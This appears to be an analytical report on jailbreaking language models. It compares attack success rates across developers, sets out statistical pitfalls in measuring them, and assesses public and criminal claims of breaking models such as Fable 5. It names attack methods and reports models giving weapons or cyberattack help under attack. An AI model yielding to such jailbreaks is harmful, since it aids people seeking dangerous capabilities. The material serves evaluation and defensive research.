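
Developers have since replaced the July flagships. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, has results for newer models, including three from November 2026. Gray Swan collects attacks through public competitions and uses them in its own tests. The tracker measures the chance that a single attempt, in one message or over several, breaks a model's safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons.

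That chance was 5.7% in chemistry and 6.2% in biology for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. It was 1.4% and 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 2.3% and 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one break in chemistry after about 12 attempts on Gemini 4 Neon and about 50 on GPT-6.2 Astra. In practice, a provider may notice a run of failures and suspend the account first.

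Google still trailed OpenAI when both faced the same test. The percentages don't show whether Google's safeguards have improved since July, because FAR.AI counted attacks that worked on most requests, while Gray Swan counts single breaks.

Success rates also varied widely between models when people attacked by hand. In a competition that Gray Swan ran from November 16 to 27, contestants attacked 24 models without knowing which was which. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, with 11.4%.

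### Single messages and longer conversations

A model that resists single prompts may give way in a longer conversation. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) of the networking company Cisco tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single prompts each and 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all models. The multi-turn attacker could change its approach after each reply. Most of the models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones have since replaced many of them.

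Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 18.10% of the time with single prompts and 73.35% over several turns. For GPT-5.4 the rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68%, and for Claude Opus 4.5 from 2.19% to 11.16%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate, at 7.89%.

The extra turns don't account for the whole difference between the single-turn and multi-turn results. Attacks on Amazon's Nova Lite succeeded less often in the multi-turn test, by 34.74 percentage points. Extra turns alone should not make a model safer, because an attacker can always begin with the prompt that works in one turn. The two tests probably used different requests or worded them differently. The results are therefore better evidence for running both kinds of test than for any estimate of how much a longer conversation helps an attacker.

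Changing a setting had a similarly large effect. When Conley and Chang switched on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of multi-turn attacks fell by 44.83 points. A customer who turns reasoning off for faster or cheaper replies may unknowingly give up much of the model's resistance.

Cisco sells security products for AI systems, so it benefits when customers believe that models need outside protection. Its tests also left out the filters and instructions that surround a deployed product, so the rates are best read as measures of the models' own resistance.

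Independent tests support the main pattern. *aiXamine* (2026) scores a range of mostly older models out of 100 for jailbreak resistance. Claude 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 all scored above 94 on two collections of fixed, direct jailbreaks, which alone would suggest that they are almost equally safe. Against PAIR, an adaptive attack, they scored 96, 75, 38 and 20 respectively.

### Models with released weights

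Some open-weight models refuse nearly every direct request but comply under simple attacks. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI with harmful requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but three attacks succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain.

None of these attacks required specialist knowledge of machine learning. The longest took about two and a half hours to develop. The quickest took 15 minutes because it reused a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model unchanged. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

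Nobody can patch downloaded copies of the model, but DeepSeek could have put filters around its official API, which Struppek and colleagues used for their attacks. Their results therefore also reflect the company's own safeguards. A jailbreak already circulating in public should have been among the easiest to block.

FAR.AI found the same contrast in a newer Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report that the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests made directly, but with up to 99.4% under a known class of attack that used the same short text each time. That text worked across every threat domain in the test, which makes it much closer to a universal jailbreak in the everyday sense than anything on the leaderboard for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

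A model with open weights can still have strong refusals. In *aiXamine*, the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B scored 99 against PAIR, higher than any of the closed models. That score applies only to attackers who don't retrain the model.

### What the spread between developers shows

Every developer's models faced the same attacks on the leaderboard, so the gap comes from differences between the models and their safeguards. According to Timm and colleagues, the strongest safeguards in their test followed more than a year of work on layered defenses, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. FAR.AI has since proposed resistance to these attacks as a minimum industry standard. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* concludes that security is now "a choice, not a limit of technology."

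That conclusion is well supported for fixed attacks built from known techniques, because two companies had already stopped all 1,500 of them from working as universal jailbreaks. It is less well supported for adaptive attacks. Every model in the Cisco and Italian studies failed some of the time, and nobody has shown how to reduce the failure rate to zero in a useful product.

Strong safeguards may also hinder legitimate users. Fable 5's service rejected all of FAR.AI's direct requests before the model replied, but the leaderboard doesn't measure how many harmless requests the same filters reject, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on December 1 that measures whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they answer harmless ones, and includes a test with common jailbreak techniques.

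A developer's past results don't reliably predict how well its next model will resist jailbreaks. Persuasion worked better on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5. The ten universal biology jailbreaks that an expert had found in Grok 4.3 no longer worked on Grok 4.5, but random search found more universal jailbreaks overall in Grok 4.5 than in Grok 4.3. Companies that rely on a model's safeguards need new test results when the version changes.

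Attackers can also choose which model to use. If Fable 5 refuses, they can try Grok or download Kimi, though the replacement may be less capable. In US and UK government tests published by NIST, the US standards agency, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop software exploits. Yet in a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5.

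## What does an attack success rate measure?

An attack success rate (ASR) is usually the share of harmful requests that an attack got a model to answer, as scored by a judge. It is seldom the share of individual attempts that worked. A tester may send dozens of prompts for each request and count the request as a success if one of them gets through. Hagendorff and colleagues arrived at 97.14% this way. Two teams can run the same attack on the same model and publish very different rates, even if both count correctly.

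### What the number estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of success rates don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. They compare a jailbreak test to a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug survive three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. Doctors want to know what this means for future patients, so they treat both rates as estimates of survival in a wider population. The requests and replies in a jailbreak test are also a sample, and the attack success rate estimates the chance that the attack would succeed on requests of that kind.

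That chance depends on what Chouldechova and colleagues call a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts. The success criterion determines which replies count as harmful answers to a given request. The goal distribution describes which harmful requests an attacker might make, and how often. The conditions are the other factors that affect the outcome, such as the attacker's access, the number of tries and the model's settings. In a test, a judge stands in for the success criterion and a list of requests stands in for the goal distribution.

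On this view, a comparison of two ASRs is sound if it meets two requirements. First, the underlying chances must be comparable, unlike two-year survival on one drug and three-year survival on another. Second, each ASR must measure its own chance accurately, so the judge must apply the intended criterion and the requests must be ones a safe model should refuse. Testing more requests narrows the margin of error but doesn't make up for failing either requirement.

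One of their examples of a bad comparison involves Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023. Generation Exploitation is an attack that varies how randomly a model picks its words. Its developers reported that it succeeded on 89% of requests, while Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) succeeded on 31%. But GCG got one reply per request, while Generation Exploitation got 392, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. If a single reply has a 1% chance of success, 392 replies will include at least one success 98% of the time, so the 58-point gap can't show which attack is better.

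Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 replies under each setting. A single reply succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly every setting, but the chance that at least one of the 49 succeeded rose as the settings became more random. The extra randomness lowered the success rate on many requests but raised it slightly above zero on others, which is often enough to produce a success in 49 tries.

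An attack success rate can also mislead if the list of requests is poor. Chu and colleagues built a benchmark from 160 requests meant to violate AI companies' usage policies, and found that models answered between 31% and 52% of them without any jailbreak. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests about political activities, they found one clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline cases and two requests that the policy plainly allows, so a model that answers most of the ten isn't necessarily unsafe.

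### One try or many

If tries are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1%, that chance is about 10% for ten tries and 63% for 100, although the attack is no more likely to succeed on the hundredth try than on the first.

Repeating a harmful request can produce a high success rate even without an attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent each of 50 harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 100 times without changing the wording. A program that looks for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successful, while a language model acting as judge counted 25. Some of the replies were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

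Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the 160 benchmark requests to the same model 50 times, with the randomness set high. Plain repetition succeeded on 83% of them. Chu and colleagues had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on that model, but they used a different judge, so the five-point difference means little. Anyone who proposes a new attack and allows it many tries should first show that it beats plain repetition with the same number of tries.

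Which of two attacks has the higher success rate can depend on how many tries each gets. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request with one that uses a fixed fictional template. With up to 25 replies for the rewriting attack and one for the template, rewriting had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for the template. When both had at most five replies, rewriting trailed by 50 percentage points. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar switch on GPT-4.1-mini. An attack that makes small random changes to the text started behind a specially trained attacking model but had overtaken it by the fifteenth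 try.

The simple formula can mislead because some requests are much harder to break than others. If each of 100 requests has a 1% chance of breaking per try, 100 tries at each will break about 63 of them. If one request always breaks and the other 99 never do, the ASR for a single try is also 1%, but 100 tries at each will break only one request.

Feng and colleagues describe this spread with a beta distribution, a curve over chances from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, a and b. After a large number of tries N, the success rate is approximately 1 − C × N^(−a), where C is Γ(a + b)/Γ(b) and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When a is small, many requests have almost no chance of success and the rate climbs slowly.

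In one of the simulations, a is 0.4 and b is 4. A single try succeeds 9% of the time on average, and 100 tries break about 74% of requests. Applying the simple formula to the same 9% would give practically 100%. Beyond 100 tries, each tenfold increase in tries leaves about 40% of the remaining requests unbroken.

From 100 tries per request, this method predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler baseline. It can therefore help estimate what a persistent attacker could do without running all 1,000 tries. But the parameters hold only for one combination of attacker, model, judge and request list, and the predicted rate includes any mistakes the judge makes in classifying responses.

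A tester can also require more than one success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if all k tries work. An attack with a 50% chance per try works at least once in ten tries 99.9% of the time, but works all ten times only 0.1% of the time. Counting a single success fits an attacker who needs one answer and can keep asking, while requiring all k is closer to the situation of someone who needs an attack to work at every step of a long task.

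### When the judge is wrong

Repeated tries also make it more likely that a judge's mistake will count as a successful attack. Suppose a model refuses every request, and the judge wrongly counts 1% of its refusals as successes. After 500 independent tries at a request, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%, so the attack's reported success rate would be about 99% when the true rate is zero.

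In practice a judge tends to repeat the same mistake on similar replies, which would lower that figure, but a search guided by the same judge's scores could raise it.

Different judges can also give the same attack very different scores. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The program that looks for refusal phrases gave it a success rate of 96.0% across three models, but the language model acting as judge gave it 2.7%. For Vicuna, 31 of the 50 final replies only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor an answer.

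For the fictional template, a classifier trained on human preferences counted no successes, while the language model gave a success rate of 37.3%. This reversed the pattern for the translation attack, where the classifier had counted far more successes than the language model. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for individual replies, so they couldn't say which judge was right.

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected 6,642 human labels for replies from four open-weight models. The prompts included direct requests and four kinds of attack. A first judge had flagged all of these replies as harmful, but people agreed in only 1,437 cases (22%) and rated the other 5,205 (78%) harmless. The paper's text swaps the two percentages, but the counts are clear.

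The first judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that were real successes, was therefore 22% on this sample. It would have been lower under a stricter human standard, because the labelers counted replies as harmful even if they complied only partially or gave instructions that wouldn't work.

Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. On average, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The classifier from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, correctly classified 45% of the replies that a small Llama model gave to direct requests, and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

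This test was unusually hard because a first judge had already selected the replies, which removed most of the plain refusals that any judge can recognize. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to replies that already look harmful, and the judges' accuracy on all the replies from an attack would be higher. The failing is still serious because those doubtful replies largely determine the ASR.

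Using several judges helps less than one might expect. For some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. Franco's rule that four of five judges must call a reply harmful guards against one judge's errors, but not errors that most of them share.

A reply's style can also affect a judge's verdict. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite replies as stories, and a human annotator confirmed that the rewriting hadn't changed which ones were harmful. The HarmBench classifier's miss rate still rose from 12% to 36%. A judge with this weakness would undercount successes for attacks that set the request inside a story.

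### Correcting the rate

A tester who knows how often a judge errs can adjust the ASR. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority view of three human annotators on 596 replies. The judges were the HarmBench classifier and three small general-purpose language models instructed to grade. Gao gives each judge's precision and its recall, the share of real successes that it catches. Readers can use these figures to calculate the ASR each judge would have reported and the number of replies the human majority counted as successes, which was about 270 (45%).

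| Judge | Precision | Recall | ASR by this judge | ASR × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% | 3% |

The same replies would give an attack success rate from 3% to 53%. The three language models had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and Gao didn't tune the instructions given to them, so larger models with better instructions might do well. The HarmBench classifier agreed with people on 90% of these replies, far more than in the test by Schwinn and colleagues, probably because this set included ordinary refusals.

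Gao recommends multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision, as do Schwinn and colleagues. For the classifier, 53% × 0.835 gives 44%, close to the human figure of 45%. For Phi-3.5-mini, the same step lowers the estimate from 36% to 29%, further from the human figure, because it removes false successes without adding the real ones that the judge missed.

Including missed successes also requires dividing by recall, which gives 36% × 0.81 / 0.648 = 45%. The match is exact here because all the figures come from the same replies. Measuring recall is laborious because people have to read replies that the judge rejected, and most of those are refusals. FAR.AI did this kind of work when it had people check its judge's decisions. Schwinn and colleagues had people label only flagged replies, so their data can't be used to count the successes the first judge missed.

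A tester also can't use the precision measured in someone else's experiment, because precision falls as successes become rarer. In Gao's set, where nearly half the replies were harmful, the HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. If it kept the same error rates on a model that complied with only 1% of requests, the measured ASR would be about 17%, and only about 6% of the flagged replies would be real successes. Multiplying that ASR by the 83.5% precision from Gao's set would give 14%, far above the true rate of 1%. A strong model's refusals are easier to recognize than many of the harmless replies in Gao's set, so the real error would probably be smaller.

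A formula in Chouldechova and colleagues' paper avoids this problem for tests with one try per request. If r is the judge's recall and f is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, the expected ASR is r × (true rate) + f × (1 − true rate). Solving for the true rate gives (ASR − f)/(r − f). In the example above, this gives the correct 1%, but if f were really 15% instead of 16%, the formula would give about 2%. When the true rate is low, as it often is for the best-defended commercial models, having people read the flagged replies is safer than relying on a correction.

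The share of successful attacks a judge catches (r) and the share of failed ones it wrongly flags (f) can both differ between models, even when the judge's overall accuracy doesn't. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that an attack actually breaks 50% of the time, and a judge that classifies 80% of the replies from each correctly. On the first model, the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, so the expected ASR is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the expected ASR is 46%. The researchers recommend that testers report the judge's errors separately for every model and every attack.

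When each request gets many tries, Schwinn and colleagues suggest collecting several flagged replies before counting the request as broken. With a precision of 22%, a single flagged reply is probably a false alarm. If the judge's errors were independent, ten flagged replies would include at least one real success 91% of the time, but the judge may well misclassify replies to the same request for the same reason.

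Text unrelated to the harm can also mislead a judge. Gao added harmless text around replies that the judges had correctly flagged, leaving the harmful part unchanged. One refusal sentence at the start made the three language-model judges reverse between 39% and 88% of their verdicts. It hardly affected the HarmBench classifier, but an attack that used the classifier's weights reversed 21 of 30 verdicts. Two people checked 80 of the reversed cases and, after settling five disagreements, found harmful content in all of them. In two of those five, the opening refusal had also misled one of the checkers.

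### From compliance to a useful answer

A judge can correctly find that a model complied even when the reply is of no use to the attacker. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides replies into five types. A rejective reply refuses, and an irrelevant one answers a different question. An unhelpful reply stays on topic but is too vague or fragmentary to act on. An incorrect reply gives wrong or unworkable instructions. Only a reply with detailed, workable guidance counts as successful.

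One study tested five attacks on four models, all from 2024 or earlier, with 200 harmful requests. Human graders counted 11% of the requests as successes, averaged over the 20 combinations of attack and model. A GPT-4 judge that rated harmfulness counted 39%, and a search for refusal phrases counted 70%. The gap was widest for an attack that hides requests inside coding and decryption tasks. When it was used on Vicuna, 94% of the replies contained no refusal phrase, but human graders counted only 2% as successes. The attack avoided refusals, but Vicuna was too weak to recover the hidden requests and answer them.

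Liu and colleagues' own judge, called FJAR, compares each reply with a reference that lists what a full answer would contain. Under FJAR, the average attack success rate was about 10%, close to the rate from human judgments. But someone has to produce the reference, and for a harmful request that means assembling the harmful information.

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count an attack as successful if the model understood the request and answered it completely and clearly. They labeled 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, none of which contained an obvious refusal. Their results imply that only about 73 (22%) met the standard. One of the existing judges they tried counted about 305 of the replies as successful, which would be an attack success rate of 92%. Two others identified none of the 73.

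Their judge, also called JailMeter, removes anything irrelevant to the request, such as disclaimers and story elements, then assesses the rest. Its verdicts matched the human labels on 97.3% of the replies. That is a strong result, but the same team set the standard, built the test and designed the judge. The standard also requires an answer to be complete but doesn't require it to be correct, so a full set of wrong instructions could pass.

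Under this standard, some small models had lower attack success rates than larger ones because they couldn't follow complicated jailbreak instructions and went off topic. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect a model's limitations as well as its safeguards, and any protection that comes from those limitations may disappear in a more capable version.

The right standard depends on the purpose of the test. A developer checking its safeguards has reason to count any compliance as a failure, because a more capable model might answer the same prompt correctly. Someone estimating the harm an attacker could do needs to know whether the answers are correct and whether they offer more than the attacker could get elsewhere.

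Correctness is hard to check for weapons instructions, which only an expert can assess. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by using harmless questions with known answers. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse questions about biology or mathematics, overcame the refusals with eight jailbreaks, and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

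(normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

The accuracy under the jailbreak covers only the questions that the model answered, so refusals don't count against it.

The jailbreak tax, or loss of accuracy, varied greatly by method. The 70-billion-parameter model normally got 93.9% of grade-school math problems right. Under PAIR, it lost up to 91% of that accuracy, which would leave it with about 8%. Other methods, such as filling the prompt with examples of answered questions, reduced its accuracy only slightly. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often a jailbreak worked and how much accuracy it preserved.

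In another test, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, was given math problems reworded to sound harmful. PAIR and a related tree-search attack got answers more than 99% of the time, but the jailbreaks in this test lowered accuracy by up to 26%.

An attacker needs the model's reply to be correct. If an attack gets replies to 99% of questions but only 8% of those replies are correct, it produces a correct answer about 8% of the time. An attack that gets replies to 20% of questions, with 94% of the replies correct, produces one about 19% of the time. Ranking the two by ASR alone would put the less useful attack first.

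Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced accuracy at least as much in larger models as in smaller ones. By contrast, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found smaller losses in stronger models when it tested 28 jailbreaks on newer Anthropic models with five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6, set to reason as long as possible, lost 7.7%. Much of the difference came from the 19 jailbreaks that used ciphers, because the stronger models could decode messages that the weaker ones could not.

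Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy under an attack that Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, describe as the strongest known against deployed safeguards. They advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable when arguing that it is safe to release.

These results are consistent with the heavy losses under PAIR, because PAIR has a language model rewrite the question, while all 28 jailbreaks here apply a fixed transformation to it. For each jailbreak and set of questions, Zhu and colleagues also used the best of ten ways of asking, so a less careful attacker would lose more. The questions were harmless and multiple-choice, and most of the jailbreaks no longer got past Anthropic's production filters.

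The tax was higher on questions that take more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on graduate-level science questions and 12.0% on a set that mostly tests recall of biology. Performance may fall further on tasks that a model carries out over many steps. In a preliminary experiment with a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance on such a task by an average of 40%.

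## How can an outsider check the claim that a tool breaks a commercial model?

An outsider can check such a claim by repeating the attack or by relying on someone who has. How much they can check depends on what the claimant releases. Academic papers often come with code and a table of results, while jailbreakers on social media usually post screenshots. Some people announce a jailbreak but keep the method private. Sellers on criminal forums advertise tools that the public can't try. A claim with little evidence may still be true, but outsiders can't tell from it how often the attack works.

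### Screenshots: Pliny and Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Soon afterward Pliny the Liberator, a researcher with a long record of jailbreaking new models, claimed on X to have "liberated" it by using several AI agents to prompt it. Pliny posted screenshots of replies about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, and a text that the researcher said was Fable 5's system prompt.

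Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company examined the examples and concluded that some had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general, public information. It said Pliny had persuaded the model to answer requests it would normally refuse, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not bypassed the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had obtained dangerous content.

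The screenshots could accidentally include replies from Opus 4.8, which takes over when Fable 5's classifiers flag a request. Someone with only a screenshot can't tell which model replied, though Anthropic can check its logs.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a jailbreak. In its reply to Pliny, Anthropic said a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Anthropic has since published a broader definition that also includes minor jailbreaks. Pliny's examples could fall short of the first definition and still count as minor jailbreaks under the second.

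Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* reported that, at the time of publication, nobody had independently verified the claim or the denial. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* adds that Anthropic had not confirmed that the system prompt was genuine. The confirmed facts were therefore that Pliny had made the claim and Anthropic had rejected it.

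Other people nevertheless repeated the claim as fact. The security expert Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that someone had bypassed the model's restriction on cyberattacks "within days." A reader who sees the claim in several places may mistake the repetitions for separate findings, when they all rely on the same screenshots.

### When the method stays private

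In July 2026 Pliny claimed to have a "universal" technique but withheld it. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement alone how many requests the technique unblocks, or whether it works on more than one kind of request. The secrecy isn't evidence either way, because keeping a powerful jailbreak private is a sensible precaution and someone with a weak one has just as much reason to keep it private.

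A claim based on a private method can be more credible if the claimant reports how many attacks worked. 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for reports of AI vulnerabilities, runs its private catalog of known jailbreaks against each new model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Fable 5 was suspended before testing finished, so Hall treats 11 as a minimum.

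The decline is more informative than any one of the three counts because the attacks came from the same catalog. But Hall doesn't give the size of the catalog or say what counted as working, so readers can't convert the counts into success rates. Anthropic may also have trained its newer models against some of the same jailbreaks, which would lower the count without making the models equally resistant to new ones. Hall also wrongly blames Pliny's post for the suspension, which followed a separate report from Amazon.

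Outsiders have more reason to believe a result whose details are withheld when the model's developer confirms it. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks. The public can't repeat that test either, but OpenAI had no commercial reason to publish an unfavorable result, and the institute had no product to sell. However, the testers had more access than an ordinary attacker would.

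### A tool advertised to criminals

The evidence for a criminal tool is often the seller's own advertising. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) describes an actor called Trim on a Russian-language cybercrime forum. Maor works for Cato Networks, which sells network security. In March 2026 Trim posted a guide to six ways of jailbreaking Claude Opus, and on June 21 returned with AI Pentest Checker, a tool that scans websites for vulnerabilities.

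Trim says the tool uses Opus 4.8 for the most serious vulnerabilities, the open-weight model GLM-5 to write the reports, and 14 additional scanning tools. Trim offered free access to the first 50 testers and looked for partners who could help make money from the tool.

Maor documents the posts but reports no test of the tool. Trim claims that one of the six techniques works "in 90% of cases", and the support Maor cites for the techniques is a reply from another forum user. The date of the guide is also uncertain. Maor gives March 13, while *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026), an account of the same research, gives March 31. The later date fits better with Maor's remark that nearly three months passed between the two posts.

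Even with a working copy of the tool, a tester would have to compare it with a version that leaves Claude out and another that uses Claude without the jailbreak. The conventional scanners can find vulnerabilities without Claude, and Claude may help with some security testing without a jailbreak, since much of that work is legitimate.

Trim also said that the instructions for Opus 4.8 came from a leaked Fable 5 system prompt. Maor calls such a leak's significance "enormous," because an attacker who knows the rules can word prompts to get around them. That seems too strong, since Fable 5's classifiers run separately from the model and Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts. A tool that runs on Opus 4.8 also can't show that anyone has broken Fable 5.

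Similar advertisements are common. *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web*, by the threat intelligence company ZeroFox, found offers of jailbreaks for Claude 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and a forum user who claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's system prompt one day after its release. ZeroFox calls these jailbreaks "alleged." The posts are good evidence that criminals are interested in jailbreaks, but not that the advertised ones work.

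Attackers' own computers can provide better evidence. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor leave logs of prompts on the computers they run on, and Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on a large collection of these logs. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that AI helped experienced hackers with work such as automating the search for unknown vulnerabilities, while novices struggled to get beyond building the tools for an attack.

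Unlike an advertisement, a prompt log shows what someone asked a model. But the logs come from people careless enough to leave them behind, and a model's help doesn't prove that they used a jailbreak, because some of the hackers may simply have asked. A Cisco researcher told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that models also have to support people who look for vulnerabilities for a living.

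### What a sound check needs

An outsider checking the claim should record the exact model version, the date, and whether the requests went through the chat page or the API, since the two may have different safeguards. For a service like Fable 5, which can hand a request to another model, the outsider should also record which model wrote each reply.

Someone other than the claimant should choose the harmful requests. A technique that works on 10% of requests will succeed about five times in 50 attempts, and a reader who sees only screenshots of those five successes can't distinguish it from a technique that always works.

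A reviewer can check a claim of universality with a small test, such as trying 20 requests once each. If the technique works on 75% of such requests, ten or fewer will succeed in only about one test in 70. If it works on 25%, more than ten will succeed in only about one test in 250. These odds assume that the requests are independent and the judging is accurate. A reviewer who tried 20 near-copies of one request would learn little about the rest of the domain.

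The reviewer should set the number of tries before starting and record every failure, including refusals, empty replies and answers from a fallback model. An attack that needs 200 tries to get one answer may still matter, but the report should include the 199 failed tries.

People who know the subject should read the replies, because a general reader can't tell whether a page of chemistry is correct or goes beyond a textbook. That reader couldn't judge Anthropic's statement, for example, that Pliny's examples contained only public information. It helps if the experts don't know which replies came from the attack, since knowing could influence their verdicts.

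The reviewer should also send the same requests to the model without the attack. If the model answers them anyway, the attack wasn't needed. Comparing the model with weaker ones instead shows how much the jailbreak adds to what people can already get elsewhere. The tests in the Amazon report included Opus alongside Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos, according to security researcher Kate Moussouris, quoted in Willison (2026).

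Finally, a third party must repeat the test, because a claimant who follows every other rule can still make a programming mistake or misread the output. They need the prompts or the program that generates them, the model settings, the request list and the judge's instructions.

### Rebuilding 30 published attacks

Papers usually provide more of this material than social media posts do. Fang and colleagues, who compared 30 attacks under common conditions (see above), also tested whether they could reproduce each attack's published success rate. They had AI agents rebuild the attacks. One agent turned the attack's paper into a plan, a second wrote the program, and a third compared the program with the plan line by line. Rebuilding an attack took 28 minutes on average.

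They then ran each attack on one model from its paper, following the original conditions as closely as possible. The average difference between the rebuilt attacks' success rates and the published ones was only +0.26 percentage points. Nearly all of the models were versions of GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so the rates themselves are now out of date.

That average makes the match look closer than it was, because positive and negative differences cancel out. Regardless of direction, the average difference was 5.7 points, or 5.9 when recalculated from the published and rebuilt rates. The differences ranged from −16 to +20 points. Eighteen of the 30 attacks came within five points of the published rate, and six differed from it by more than ten.

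Gaps of this size can arise even if the agents made no mistakes. If an attack has an 80% chance of success on each of 50 requests, the success rates of two runs will differ by about six percentage points on average through luck alone. Some papers also omit settings such as the number of retries, and a hosted model may give different replies to the same request.

The procedure also favored higher rates. When a rebuilt attack fell more than ten points short, an agent looked for the cause and revised the program, but attacks that scored too high were not corrected. In the six cases with the largest shortfalls, revision reduced the average gap from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without revision, the overall average would have been roughly −1.5 instead of +0.26. This is still a small difference, but a reviewer who wants an unbiased answer should investigate surprisingly good results as carefully as bad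 ones.

The largest overshoot came from an attack with a published success rate of 68%. The rebuilt version reached 88%, partly because it retried more persistently, so it was a stronger attack rather than an exact copy.

Access to the original code also matters. Fang and colleagues had it for 22 attacks and worked from the paper alone for the other eight. Going by the rates they list, attacks rebuilt with code averaged about two percentage points above the published figures, while those rebuilt from the paper alone averaged about 4.5 points below. In a separate experiment, they rebuilt five attacks both ways. The average success rate was 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code, while the published average was 77.0%. For one of the five attacks, having the code raised the success rate by 48.6 points.

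An outsider who fails to reproduce an attack from its description may have missed a detail rather than disproved the claim. Reproducing the attack from the description alone is better evidence that the idea works than running the original program, because the rebuilt version can't have inherited a mistake from that program.

### The same number from the same judge

Reproducing a paper's success rate doesn't show that the rate was right. Fang and colleagues kept each paper's own judge where they could, which is the correct way to test whether the attack behaves as described, but it also repeats the judge's errors in the new result.

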